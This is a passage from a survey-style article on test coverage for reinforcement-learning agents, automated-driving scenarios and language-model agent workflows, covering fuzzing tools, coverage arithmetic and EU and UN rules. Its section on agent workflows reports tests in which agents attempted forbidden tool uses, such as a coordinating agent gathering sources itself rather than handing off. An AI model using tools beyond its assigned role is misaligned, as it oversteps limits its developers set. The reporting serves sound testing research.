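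| CARLA, imitation of an expert | 181 | 53 | 86 | 113 |
| ACAS Xu | 268 | 46 | 183 | 138 |
| Landmark game | 85 | 29 | 52 | 185 |
| Walking robot | 658 | 367 | 126 | 281 |

Removing novelty from CureFuzz lowered the number of crashes on every policy, by 44% to 84%. This is the best evidence that rewarding novelty can help, and it conflicts with the replication of MDPFuzz. Calculation time may account for part of the difference, since CureFuzz spends about a hundredth of a second or less on each test and MDPFuzz spends up to a second. The figures for MDPFuzz are less reliable, because He and colleagues used Pang and colleagues' released code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs. He and colleagues also did not compare CureFuzz with random testing.

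In the same experiment, state coverage appeared to be a poor guide to crashes. With 5 bins per variable, CureFuzz had the highest coverage on all five policies and usually found the most crashes. But between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the tool with higher coverage found fewer crashes on four of the five policies. In the landmark game, G-Model had the lowest coverage of the three tools but found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz, because it concentrated on starts near the edges of the playing area. For the first CARLA policy, MDPFuzz had higher coverage than G-Model with 5 or 100 bins but lower coverage with 10, so the number of bins can change which tool looks more thorough.

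He and colleagues also used the grid to count different kinds of crash, treating all crashes in one cell as the same kind. With 100 bins, CureFuzz's 268 ACAS Xu crashes fell into 17 cells. In the landmark game, almost every crash had its own cell, because the grid has so many cells that even crashes with the same cause rarely share one.

### Starting with the hardest tasks

A search guided by reward needs runs that go badly but don't quite fail, and well-trained agents may produce few of these. In Cart Pole, for instance, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every run that lasts the full 500 steps earns 500 points, so a tester cannot tell from the reward which of these runs came close to failure.

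In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) present PRT, a method that uses people's knowledge of the task to choose the first tests. It begins with the situations a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart that starts near the edge of its range at high speed. It then spreads later tests evenly by placing them in the largest gaps left by earlier ones. If the tests so far have used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next is close to 1, because that is the point farthest from any earlier value.

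They chose agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |

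MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed more than four times as many tests as random testing on Cart Pole, even though each also received 2,000 passing tests in advance. MDPFuzz was by far the best on Mountain Car, where low-reward runs surround the failures and lead the search towards them. PRT did worse there because the hardest starting positions were not quite where Lin and colleagues had expected. PRT's lead over CureFuzz on the humanoid robot could be due to chance.

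The humanoid result for MDPFuzz doesn't include novelty because Lin and colleagues switched off novelty scoring. Scoring a single run took about 553 seconds, so preparing the 2,000 starting tests would have taken more than 12 days.

These results are consistent with the replication, in which both versions of MDPFuzz usually beat random testing. That study counted all the failures in 5,000 tests, and a tool that is slow to find its first failure may then find many others nearby. A developer checking whether a nearly flawless agent can fail at all needs to find one failure quickly, while a developer collecting examples for retraining may prefer a tool that finds many. PRT's advantage suggests that spreading tests over starting situations helps, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of even spacing from that of trying the hardest cases first.

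### Failures that no agent could avoid

If a tester starts the drone 8 km from the nearest place to land with 1% battery, it will crash whatever its policy does. Such a test reveals no fault. Researchers therefore have to define both what counts as a failure and how they know that a better agent could have avoided it:

| Study | What counts as a failure | How it excludes impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
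| Pang and colleagues | a collision, or the walking robot's head touching the ground | limits starts to valid ranges and uses the simulator's own checks |
| He and colleagues | the same kinds of crash; low reward alone does not count | discards illegal starts and those that begin with a crash |
| Lin and colleagues | the pole tips over or the cart leaves its track, the lander crashes, the car takes more than 200 steps, or the robot falls | confirms that the hardest starts are solvable, and supplies stronger agents for three of the four tasks |
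| Betten and colleagues | the game ends within ten steps | keeps a test only if at least one of several agents passes it |

The checks in the first two rows show that a situation is legal, but not that an agent could survive it. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They used MDPFuzz to collect at least 20,000 failures of the best agent in each of four simple video games, then ran other strong agents from the same starting states. The share of tests that at least one agent passed was 89% in Seaquest, 74% in Asterix, 63% in Breakout and 38% in Space Invaders.

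Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining tests are impossible, though the agents may instead all share a weakness. If many are impossible, more than half of the "failures" in Space Invaders could be no evidence of a fault in the agent, and a raw count of crashes can badly overstate the number of faults. Their ten-step limit also restricts the test to immediate mistakes, so it would miss a failure that develops slowly, like the ACAS Xu collision that took 159 seconds.

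Their main aim was to build test suites that work for more than one agent. They score each test by the share of agents that fail it, or 0 if all of them fail. With 15 agents, a test that 12 fail scores 0.8. To keep the suite varied, they place the tests on a grid by how differently the agents behave and how confident the agents are, and keep only the hardest test in each cell. Compared with taking the 2,500 hardest tests, this increased the number of different situations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders and by about half in Asterix and Seaquest. The number fell slightly in Breakout.

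Betten and colleagues then tried the suites on 20 agents not used to choose them. On solvable tests that the best Breakout agent had failed, these agents failed only 23.5% of the time, compared with 88% in Space Invaders. Choosing tests by the 15-agent score raised the failure rates by about 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. The Breakout result suggests that when an agent is retrained, a suite built around the old agent's failures may miss most of the new one's.

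## Scenario coverage in automated driving

Testers of automated vehicles usually list situations that a person would recognize, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, rather than dividing raw numbers into bins as researchers do with reinforcement learning agents. They then measure the share of these situations in which they have tested the vehicle. This measure does not depend on the vehicle's software, so it works for any driving system.

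### From situations to concrete tests

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring how well tests cover the situations that autonomous robots in general can meet. A robot can get into a wide range of situations without close supervision, so its testers need to know that they have tried enough of them. The testers list the features of the surroundings that matter and the values each can take, then check that the tests include those values and combinations of them. The coverage score is a number, so a program can generate tests to raise it. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, apply the approach to a drone that flies in a mine.

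The list of scenarios depends on the vehicle's operational design domain. As in aviation, this domain is the set of conditions the vehicle is meant for, here particular roads, hours and weather. A scenario type is a recurring traffic situation within that domain, such as a lane change or a cut-in. A concrete scenario is one instance of a type with every number fixed. For example, an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car, at 70 km/h, moves into its lane 15 metres ahead.

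A single scenario type contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) therefore separate two questions that a tester has to answer before stopping: whether the list of types is complete, and whether each type has been tested enough.

A list of situations also lets testers compare an explicit plan with a learned policy, because they can put both systems in the same situations. For instance, the delivery drone's limits of 20% battery and 12 m/s wind are the same whether the written plan or the two-neuron network controls it. Testers cannot compare 90% branch coverage of a plan with 90% neuron coverage of a network, because the two percentages measure different things.

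| List of situations | Number of situations | Failures of the written plan | Failures of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery sufficient or low, wind light or strong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| five battery bands, five wind bands | 25 | 0 | 4 |

The first row uses the four tests the network passed earlier. The second row uses one test from the middle of each band, with batteries from 10% to 90% and winds from 2 to 18 m/s. The network wrongly flies on at 14 m/s with the battery at 50%, 70% or 90%, and at 18 m/s with the battery at 90%. Both systems reach 100% coverage on both lists, so only the failures on the finer list show which is better.

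The comparison is harder when a vehicle's own choices change the situation. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others. One version of the driving system pulls in too close to another car, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same test doesn't check how it changes lanes. A fair count would record what happened during each run, not only how the tester set it up.

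### Covering combinations of features

Suppose a tester describes each situation by ten features, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, and gives each feature five possible values. This produces 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 combinations. If each took a minute to simulate, one computer would need more than 18 years to run them all. A thousand computers could finish in a week, but with 20 features they would need about 180,000 years.

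Testers can shorten the list by requiring only small groups of values to occur together:

| What the tests must include | How to count the targets | Targets | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| every single value | 10 × 5 | 50 | 5 |
| every pair of values | 45 pairs of features × 5<sup>2</sup> | 1,125 | between 25 and 45 |
| every triple of values | 120 triples of features × 5<sup>3</sup> | 15,000 | at least 125 |
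| every full combination | 5<sup>10</sup> | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

So few tests can cover all the pairs because each test includes 45 of them. Any two features have 25 pairs of values, so fewer than 25 tests can never be enough. The following method always works with 45:

1. Number each feature's values from 0 to 4, and pick two numbers, *x* and *y*, from the same range.
2. Set the first five features to *x*, *y*, *x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y* and *x* + 3*y*, going back to 0 after 4. Give the other five features the same five values in the same order.
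3. Repeat this for all 25 choices of *x* and *y*. The only pairs still missing are those in which a feature and its copy have different values.
4. Add 20 tests in which the first five features all have one value and the other five all have a different one.

A suite that covers all pairs will trigger any failure that two feature values are enough to cause. Suppose a camera misreads traffic lights whenever the road is wet and the sun is low. At least one of the 45 tests combines those conditions. The tester could still miss the fault if a closed lane in that test stops the car before it reaches the lights.

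The suite is not guaranteed to catch failures that need three values, for example if the camera fails only when there is also a lorry ahead. Each test includes 120 triples, so 45 tests can include at most 5,400 of the 15,000, leaving at least 64% untested. Some pairs may be impossible, such as snow on a hot day, and the tester has to remove them from the list, as Stefani and colleagues did for aircraft.

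Covering all pairs also improves on random testing less than one might expect. Any particular pair has a 1 in 25 chance of occurring in a random test, so 45 random tests have an 84% chance of including it, and 113 have a 99% chance.

### Whether the list is complete

A tester who covers every scenario on a list may still miss situations that occur on real roads, and someone can always think of another one. Adding one new object to a familiar scene may be enough to challenge the system, and Hauer and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo. They suggest using recorded traffic to estimate whether the list is missing any reasonably common type of scenario.

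They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect picture cards without knowing which card is in the next packet. Suppose there are 50 equally common scenario types. The first encounter always shows a new type. Once a driver has seen 49 types, the last one takes another 50 encounters on average. Adding up all the stages gives

50/50 + 50/49 + 50/48 + … + 50/1 ≈ 225 encounters.

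In practice, types are not equally common, and most of the waiting is for the rarest ones. A type that occurs once in 10,000 encounters takes 10,000 encounters on average to appear. The chance of missing a type with probability *p* in *S* encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*S*</sup>. For *p* = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% only after about 30,000 encounters and to 1% after about 46,000.

Hauer and colleagues add one hypothetical missing type to a list of scenario types and simulate how many encounters it would take to see every type. The table gives the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing them all. The researchers based the list of six city types on American driving data and made up the other three lists.

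| List | Missing type occurs once in 1,000 encounters | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway, 15 types | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| highway, 45 types | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| city, 6 types | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| city, 30 types | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |

The result depends largely on the rarest type and hardly at all on the length of the list. The list of 30 city types needs over 62,000 encounters even when the missing type is fairly common, because some of the other types on it occur only once in 10,000 encounters. In the last column, the two highway figures are about 11% higher than the 460,515 given by the formula. No other type on those lists is rare enough to explain the difference, so the simulation probably contains a small error.

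Hauer and colleagues give the example of a company that has recorded 50,000 highway encounters of 45 types. This is more than the 46,561 in the table, so they conclude with 99% probability that no missing type occurs as often as once in 10,000 encounters. The calculation shows only that such a type would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the recordings. The probability that the list is complete also depends on how likely it was that types were missing in the first place.

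The conclusion also applies to only one missing type at a time, and many very rare types can add up. Suppose there are 1,000 unlisted types that each occur once in a million encounters. About 49 of them would appear in the 50,000 recordings and be added to the list. The next 10,000 encounters would include nine or ten from the 951 types still missing. A company could instead finalize its list first and then record 46,050 new encounters. If they all matched types on the list, the limit of one in 10,000 would apply to the combined rate of all missing types.

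Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent encounters, but consecutive encounters on the same road tend to be alike. If they came in runs of ten of the same type, 50,000 recordings would count as only 5,000 independent ones, enough to rule out a type that occurs once in about 1,100 encounters. Recordings from flat country, however many, are also unlikely to include the situations that drivers meet in mountains. For this reason, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, check whether the collected scenarios cover all the relevant aspects of the operating domain.

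People also have to decide what counts as a separate type of scenario. Software can group recordings automatically, but the number of groups depends on how it measures similarity, and the groups may not match situations a person would recognize. The same recordings could therefore support a claim of complete coverage under one grouping but not another.

### Whether covering situations finds faults

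For several years, researchers proposed lists of situations without checking whether covering them exposed more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes work by Andrews and colleagues, who produced test sets small enough to run but did not evaluate how many faults those tests exposed. Zendel and colleagues ran their tests on only one vision system.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* planted faults in the software of a simple simulated car and compared tests generated for situation coverage with randomly generated tests. The two methods performed similarly, with a "very slight advantage" for situation coverage. In a later experiment at a simulated road junction, with planted faults and varied environmental conditions, situation coverage had no advantage over random generation.

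These experiments use simple simulated vehicles and particular ways of dividing up situations, so a better list might give better results. But there is also a general reason to expect small differences. Hauer and colleagues point out that dividing the possible inputs into blocks and testing each block is not always better than choosing tests at random from the whole range. It was no better for the activation patterns of the drone's network.

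Newer measures try to count only the parts of a situation that could affect the vehicle. *SCOUT* (2025) describes PhysCov, a 2023 measure by Hildebrandt and colleagues that combines the vehicle's sensor readings with its dynamics (how it can move) to estimate the region that could influence it during a test drive. This is a sensible way to group situations, because a parked lorry matters to a car travelling at 50 km/h if it is 20 metres ahead, but not if it is 300 metres behind. Another measure, parameter coverage, checks whether the simulations have exercised the variables that the system's decisions depend on.

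*SCOUT* objects that such measures often rely on one simulator's abstractions or on an explicit model of the surroundings, which makes them hard to use elsewhere. An earlier review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), found that researchers did not use standard terms and needed to evaluate their methods more rigorously. Without shared definitions, two teams can both report "scenario coverage" but count different things.

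Situation lists have at least one advantage over neuron coverage, which was a poor guide to failures in steering networks. A tester can see from a gap in the list what to test next, such as driving at night in the rain, but can't tell this from an inactive neuron.

### Choosing tests within a scenario type

A broad category can hide a fault even when the list itself is complete. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated driving systems, makes it possible to work out an example. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

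*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, β is the strongest braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time it takes to reach full force. For a car whose passengers are seated and belted, the rule assumes 6 m/s<sup>2</sup>, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. If the other car is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 0.94 seconds, which is a gap of 7.9 metres. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

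Suppose that a fault delays braking to 0.4 seconds. The car then needs 1.24 seconds, or a gap of 10.4 metres, to avoid a collision. It passes a test with a gap of 15 metres but crashes in a test with a gap of 8 metres, where the rule requires it to avoid a collision. A list with one entry for "a car 30 km/h slower cuts in" would count either test as full coverage. If the tester chose the gap at random between 8 and 50 metres, the test would expose the fault only about 6% of the time.

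Hauer and colleagues therefore recommend organizing tests by scenario type, then searching each type for extreme cases, where failures are more likely. White and Cohen's boundary tests for programs and PRT's first tests for reinforcement learning agents are based on similar reasoning.

The most difficult case differs between systems, so testers have to search for it again after each new version. This is a problem for companies that want to reuse recorded drives as tests. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recordings is generally equivalent to random testing, because a drive that challenges one system may be irrelevant to another. Recordings are more useful for learning which scenario types exist and how often they occur.

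### Simulated and real roads

Testers run most scenarios in simulation, since real driving is far too slow. Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation, based on the average distance between fatal accidents on German motorways, that a test vehicle would have to drive 6.61 billion kilometres. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the required distance into a number of scenarios and finds that testers could feasibly simulate only about a tenth of them. It suggests that other ways to reduce the effort could close the gap.

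A simulated test is useful only if the vehicle would behave in much the same way on a real road. Lesage and Alexander, who test robots that work alongside people, note that the safety case must show that the simulated environment represents the real one. If a simulator draws wet roads without reflections, a tester can cover "wet road, low sun" without exposing the camera to glare, and the coverage score would be the same as with a better simulator.

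Under the European rules, manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical ones, and cannot use simulation to replace the physical tests on the official list. The comparison helps, but agreement in ordinary scenarios is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in the most dangerous ones, which are also the hardest to stage on a track.

### What standards and laws require

Regulators ask manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios, and in some cases add a short list of required tests. None of the main standards and laws sets a general percentage of scenarios that a manufacturer must cover.

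ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety during development. It covers only limited-access highways. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) adds a method for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. Both standards are voluntary.

The European regulation has been binding since 2022 and covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. Its minimum list of scenarios includes lane changes, turns across traffic, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entry and exit, and toll stations. Manufacturers use those relevant to their operating domain. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h, for example, must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h.

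Manufacturers must also generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", including failures of the system. They must document their method and provide evidence for the numbers they choose, and they should not limit those numbers to values in existing databases. This partly answers the objection about unlisted situations, although someone still has to foresee them.

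The regulation is less definite about coverage scores. Approval authorities *may* analyse test coverage and set minimum thresholds. They must check that the manufacturer's plans are robust enough to demonstrate safety, and the regulation gives "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios as an example. Two authorities could therefore accept different amounts of testing.

Coverage is only part of the evidence. The manufacturer must also show that the system does not increase risk compared with human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The regulation gives an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this target through driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. This would take 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, more than five years.

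In March 2026, the EU removed its limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives a more specific list of tests for these cars. In one, testers place the smallest relevant object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at both ends of a ramp. The authority sets the criteria for passing and can require more scenarios from the operating domain. A detailed list is more realistic here than for city driving because the cars travel at no more than 30 km/h in a restricted area.

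The United Nations has chosen a less prescriptive approach. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

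UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 share a technical basis. Regulation No. 185 is binding in countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can adopt into their own law.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft that went forward for adoption. The manufacturer prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer must then monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events, which can reveal situations that the analysis missed.

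According to the record of a March 2026 meeting that accompanies UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. This avoids treating a fixed list of test scenarios as complete, but the result depends heavily on how well assessors spot gaps.

SAE's *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) proposed in April that assessors should be able to name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. The proposal would also let them vary the conditions of existing tests, up to and beyond the boundaries of the operating domain. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments to both UN texts.

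## Workflow coverage for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching the web or passing a task to another agent. The rest of the program is ordinary code that carries out the model's choices and blocks those the developers have ruled out. Testers can list the parts of this code, as they can for the delivery drone's written plan, but the model, a learned policy, chooses which parts run. Many developers also rent the model from another company and cannot inspect its neurons, so researchers have mostly measured how much of the system around the model the tests exercise.

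### Thirteen targets for a customer-service agent

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh draw a workflow as a graph of agents and tools. Lines on the graph show which tools each agent may use, which it may not, and which other agents it can hand a conversation to.

Their main example is an airline's customer-service program with three agents. A triage agent reads each request and passes it on. The FAQ agent answers questions with a lookup tool, and the seat-booking agent changes seats with an update tool. Both return the conversation to the triage agent when they have finished. The graph gives 13 test targets:

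| Kind of target | What the tests must include | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | each agent taking part | 3 |
| Permitted tool use | the FAQ agent looks up an answer; the seat-booking agent updates a seat | 2 |
| Forbidden tool use | the triage agent is tempted to use either tool, and each of the others to use its colleague's | 4 |
| Hand-off | from the triage agent to each of the others, and back | 4 |

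Two conversations could cover nine of these. One in which a customer changes seats would cover the triage and seat-booking agents, the seat update, and a hand-off in each direction. Another in which a customer asks about baggage would add the FAQ agent, the lookup, and two more hand-offs. Four more tests, each prompting an agent to use a tool it shouldn't, would cover the rest.

A restriction counts as covered only if there is evidence that it took effect, such as a refused call. The FAQ agent changes no seats while answering a question about baggage, but this doesn't show that it would refuse to change one.

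Because agents can return a conversation to the triage agent any number of times, the graph has infinitely many paths, but the list of targets is finite. When the list is long, most of the targets are restrictions. If *n* agents each have one tool of their own, there are *n* permitted tool uses and *n*(*n* − 1) forbidden ones. The largest workflow in the study has 12 agents and 12 tools, and 132 of its 167 targets are restrictions.

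### How many targets the tests reached

A tester can set the drone's battery to 12% to reach a particular branch, but can trigger a hand-off only by writing a message that leads the model under test to make it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write these messages without naming the agent or tool each message was meant to reach. If a message failed to reach it, the model writing the messages received a record of what had happened and tried again, up to five times. In one workflow, an agent was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language agent. It answered the first three requests for help in Spanish itself and handed over only the fourth.

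They tested ten workflows built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents:

| Kind of target | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 49 | no separate result |
| Permitted tool uses | 65 | tests reached 45 (69%) |
| Forbidden tool uses | 248 | agents attempted 23 (9%) |
| Hand-offs | 41 | tests reached 31 (76%) |
| Total | 403 | |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 hand-offs. Those denominators would make the total 420, but the abstract also gives the total as 403. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they match the sums of the results for the individual workflows.

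In four small workflows, where every tool was at most one hand-off from the start, the tests reached all seven permitted tool uses. Most of the misses elsewhere involved longer routes or agents with overlapping jobs. In another workflow, the tests reached only 13 of 24 permitted tool uses, partly because some of the "tools" were really hand-offs that the test program could not call. No message could have covered these hand-offs, so they resemble unreachable branches in code.

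Six of the ten workflows had at least one violation. In one, a coordinating agent that was asked to find sources immediately tried to gather them itself instead of passing the job to the search specialist. Such attempts show that the model does not always keep to its role, but the danger may be smaller than they suggest, because the test program gave agents stand-ins for forbidden tools, which recorded and refused each call. In the original customer-service program, the triage agent has no tools, so it could not have made such a call.

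The results also don't show how many of the other 225 restrictions produced a refusal, so the coverage of restrictions is unknown. Kahani and Bagherzadeh didn't compare their tests with random messages or plant faults in the workflows, though they name planting faults as the next step. There is no evidence yet that covering the graph finds more faults.

### Code that handles the model's output

Developers call the code around the model a harness. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents. They traced the code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads which tool the model has chosen and decides what to do if the call fails. That code makes up 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches.

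They then measured how much of this code the developers' own tests covered, and how many mutants of it those tests killed:

| Agent | Purpose | Branches covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | coding | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | coding | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | general | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Browser Use | web browsing | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| GPT Researcher | research reports | 11.49% | 4.47% |
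| RD-Agent | data-driven research | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | | 41.18% | 33.60% |

Agents with higher branch coverage nearly always had more of their mutants killed. Across the ten agents, Kendall's τ, the measure Inozemtseva and Holmes used for Java programs, is 0.87. Much of this correlation is automatic, as it was in the Java study. Tests can't kill mutants they don't reach, and they failed to reach about 38% of them. They ran another 26% without failing, so they killed only a little over half of the mutants they reached.

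Tests of an agent's workflow usually replace the language model with a stand-in that returns scripted responses. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) presents this as a way to make tests repeatable. Scripting also lets a tester cover rare branches, for example by returning a response with a missing field. But a suite built this way could cover every branch without running the real model, so its coverage score would provide no information about what the model chooses.

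Scripting a useful model response for a test can be difficult. Xiong and colleagues looked at 700 of the checks that depend on model output. The developers' tests covered every outcome of 26% of these checks, some outcomes of another 25%, and no outcomes of the rest. They fully covered 38% of the checks that handle tool calls, but only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work. A tool call has a fixed format, so a tester can list the ways it might vary, while coordination often depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. Kimi Code's scores were high, probably because its developers had written reusable helpers that produce realistic responses and sequences of events.

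Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It looks up the definitions it needs to build realistic inputs. In two hours per project it raised coverage of the model-dependent branches by 25 percentage points on average. They then tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed:

| Tool | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
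| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without its support for realistic inputs | 15 | 5 |
| Best existing tools | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester achieved the largest gains in coverage and found the most bugs, but it also produced more realistic inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. It still missed 83% of the bugs, even though each tool received the function or class that contained the bug, so aiming tests at faulty code is often not enough to expose the fault.

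HarnessTester found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones. One was in Browser Use, which saves a history of the agent's actions and should remove passwords and other secrets from it. The code checked lists for secrets but skipped any list inside another list, so a secret stored there remained in the saved file. This is an ordinary programming mistake, and a test can expose it without the real model.

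### Estimating the number of paths

With the real model running, testers can record the path it takes, which is the sequence of actions and tools in one run. They cannot list every possible path in advance, so they don't know what share they have seen. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author proposal, borrows a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the number they have seen only once or twice.

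If testers have seen *d* different paths, *f*<sub>1</sub> of them exactly once and *f*<sub>2</sub> exactly twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose 100 runs followed 40 different paths, 20 of them once and 5 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 20<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 5) = 80 paths, so estimated path coverage is 40/80, or 50%.

The formula works best if all paths are equally common. Suppose there are *N* of them and each occurs λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur, we should expect

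- *N*e<sup>−λ</sup> paths that nobody has seen,
- *N*λe<sup>−λ</sup> paths seen once, and
- *N*λ<sup>2</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/2 paths seen twice.

Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives *N*e<sup>−λ</sup>, which is the number unseen.

Real agents follow some paths far more often than others, so the formula tends to underestimate the total number of paths. For example, the agent might have another 1,000 paths that each occur once in a million runs. A hundred runs would miss all of them about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then stay at 80 when the true total is about 1,080. It is therefore safer to treat 50% as an upper limit on coverage.

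The estimate also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. Bhardwaj points out that a provider may reuse stored responses or update the model during testing. An agent with a memory can change even if nobody updates it, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such an agent is not the same system from one week to the next. The estimate applies only to the requests that the testers chose, so a hundred runs of a seat change don't show how many paths a refund request would produce.

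One more run can move the score in an unexpected direction:

| Result of run 101 | Different paths | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a new path | 41 | 41 + 21<sup>2</sup>/10 ≈ 85 | 48% |
| a path seen once before | 40 | 40 + 19<sup>2</sup>/12 ≈ 70 | 57% |

This makes sense for an estimate, because repeats are a sign that few paths are left to find. But the score, like Yuan and colleagues' NLC, can fall when testers add a test. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it can fall temporarily. A search designed to raise the score could favor repeating old paths over finding new ones.

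On long tasks, almost every run may follow its own path. If 96 of 100 runs each follow a unique path and the other four form two matching pairs, the estimate is 2,402 paths and coverage is 4%. With one matching pair the estimate would be 4,901, and with three it would be about 1,570. With none, the formula divides by zero. The estimate depends so heavily on one or two matching pairs that it is little help to a tester deciding when to stop.

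Bhardwaj also proposes that suites with higher coverage find more faults, and cites experiments as support. For those experiments, Bhardwaj reports how much text the models produced, what it cost and how long it took, but not how many faults the suites found. Experiments with planted faults are still in preparation.

### How many runs each test needs

Unlike the drone's written plan, a language model may respond differently each time it receives the same request. If an agent mishandles a request in 10% of runs, a tester who runs it once will miss the problem 90% of the time. The tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 runs if the agent fails only 1% of the time.

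Showing that an agent is good enough can take even more runs. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 90% of its test runs. Recalculating the likely range of its true success rate gives these results:

| Runs | Passed | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | undecided |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | undecided |
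| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

If each of the six customer-service conversations needed 200 runs, covering the 13 targets would take 1,200 runs. Bhardwaj suggests stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, which would reduce this number.

The coverage score also depends on chance, because the same message may trigger a hand-off in one run and not in the next. Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a hand-off as covered once any of up to five attempts triggered it. A hand-off with only a 20% chance of being triggered in each attempt would therefore count as covered 67% of the time. Five attempts are also too few to rule out a violation. An agent that used a forbidden tool in 10% of attempts would have a 59% chance of not using it in any of the five. The four workflows with no observed violations could therefore still have some. Kahani and Bagherzadeh evaluated each workflow only once and do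 not treat the absence of violations as a guarantee.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. But the steps usually aren't independent. As Richard and colleagues explain, each output becomes part of the next input, so a mistake at one step can put the agent in a situation that separate tests of the later steps didn't cover.

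### Covering written instructions

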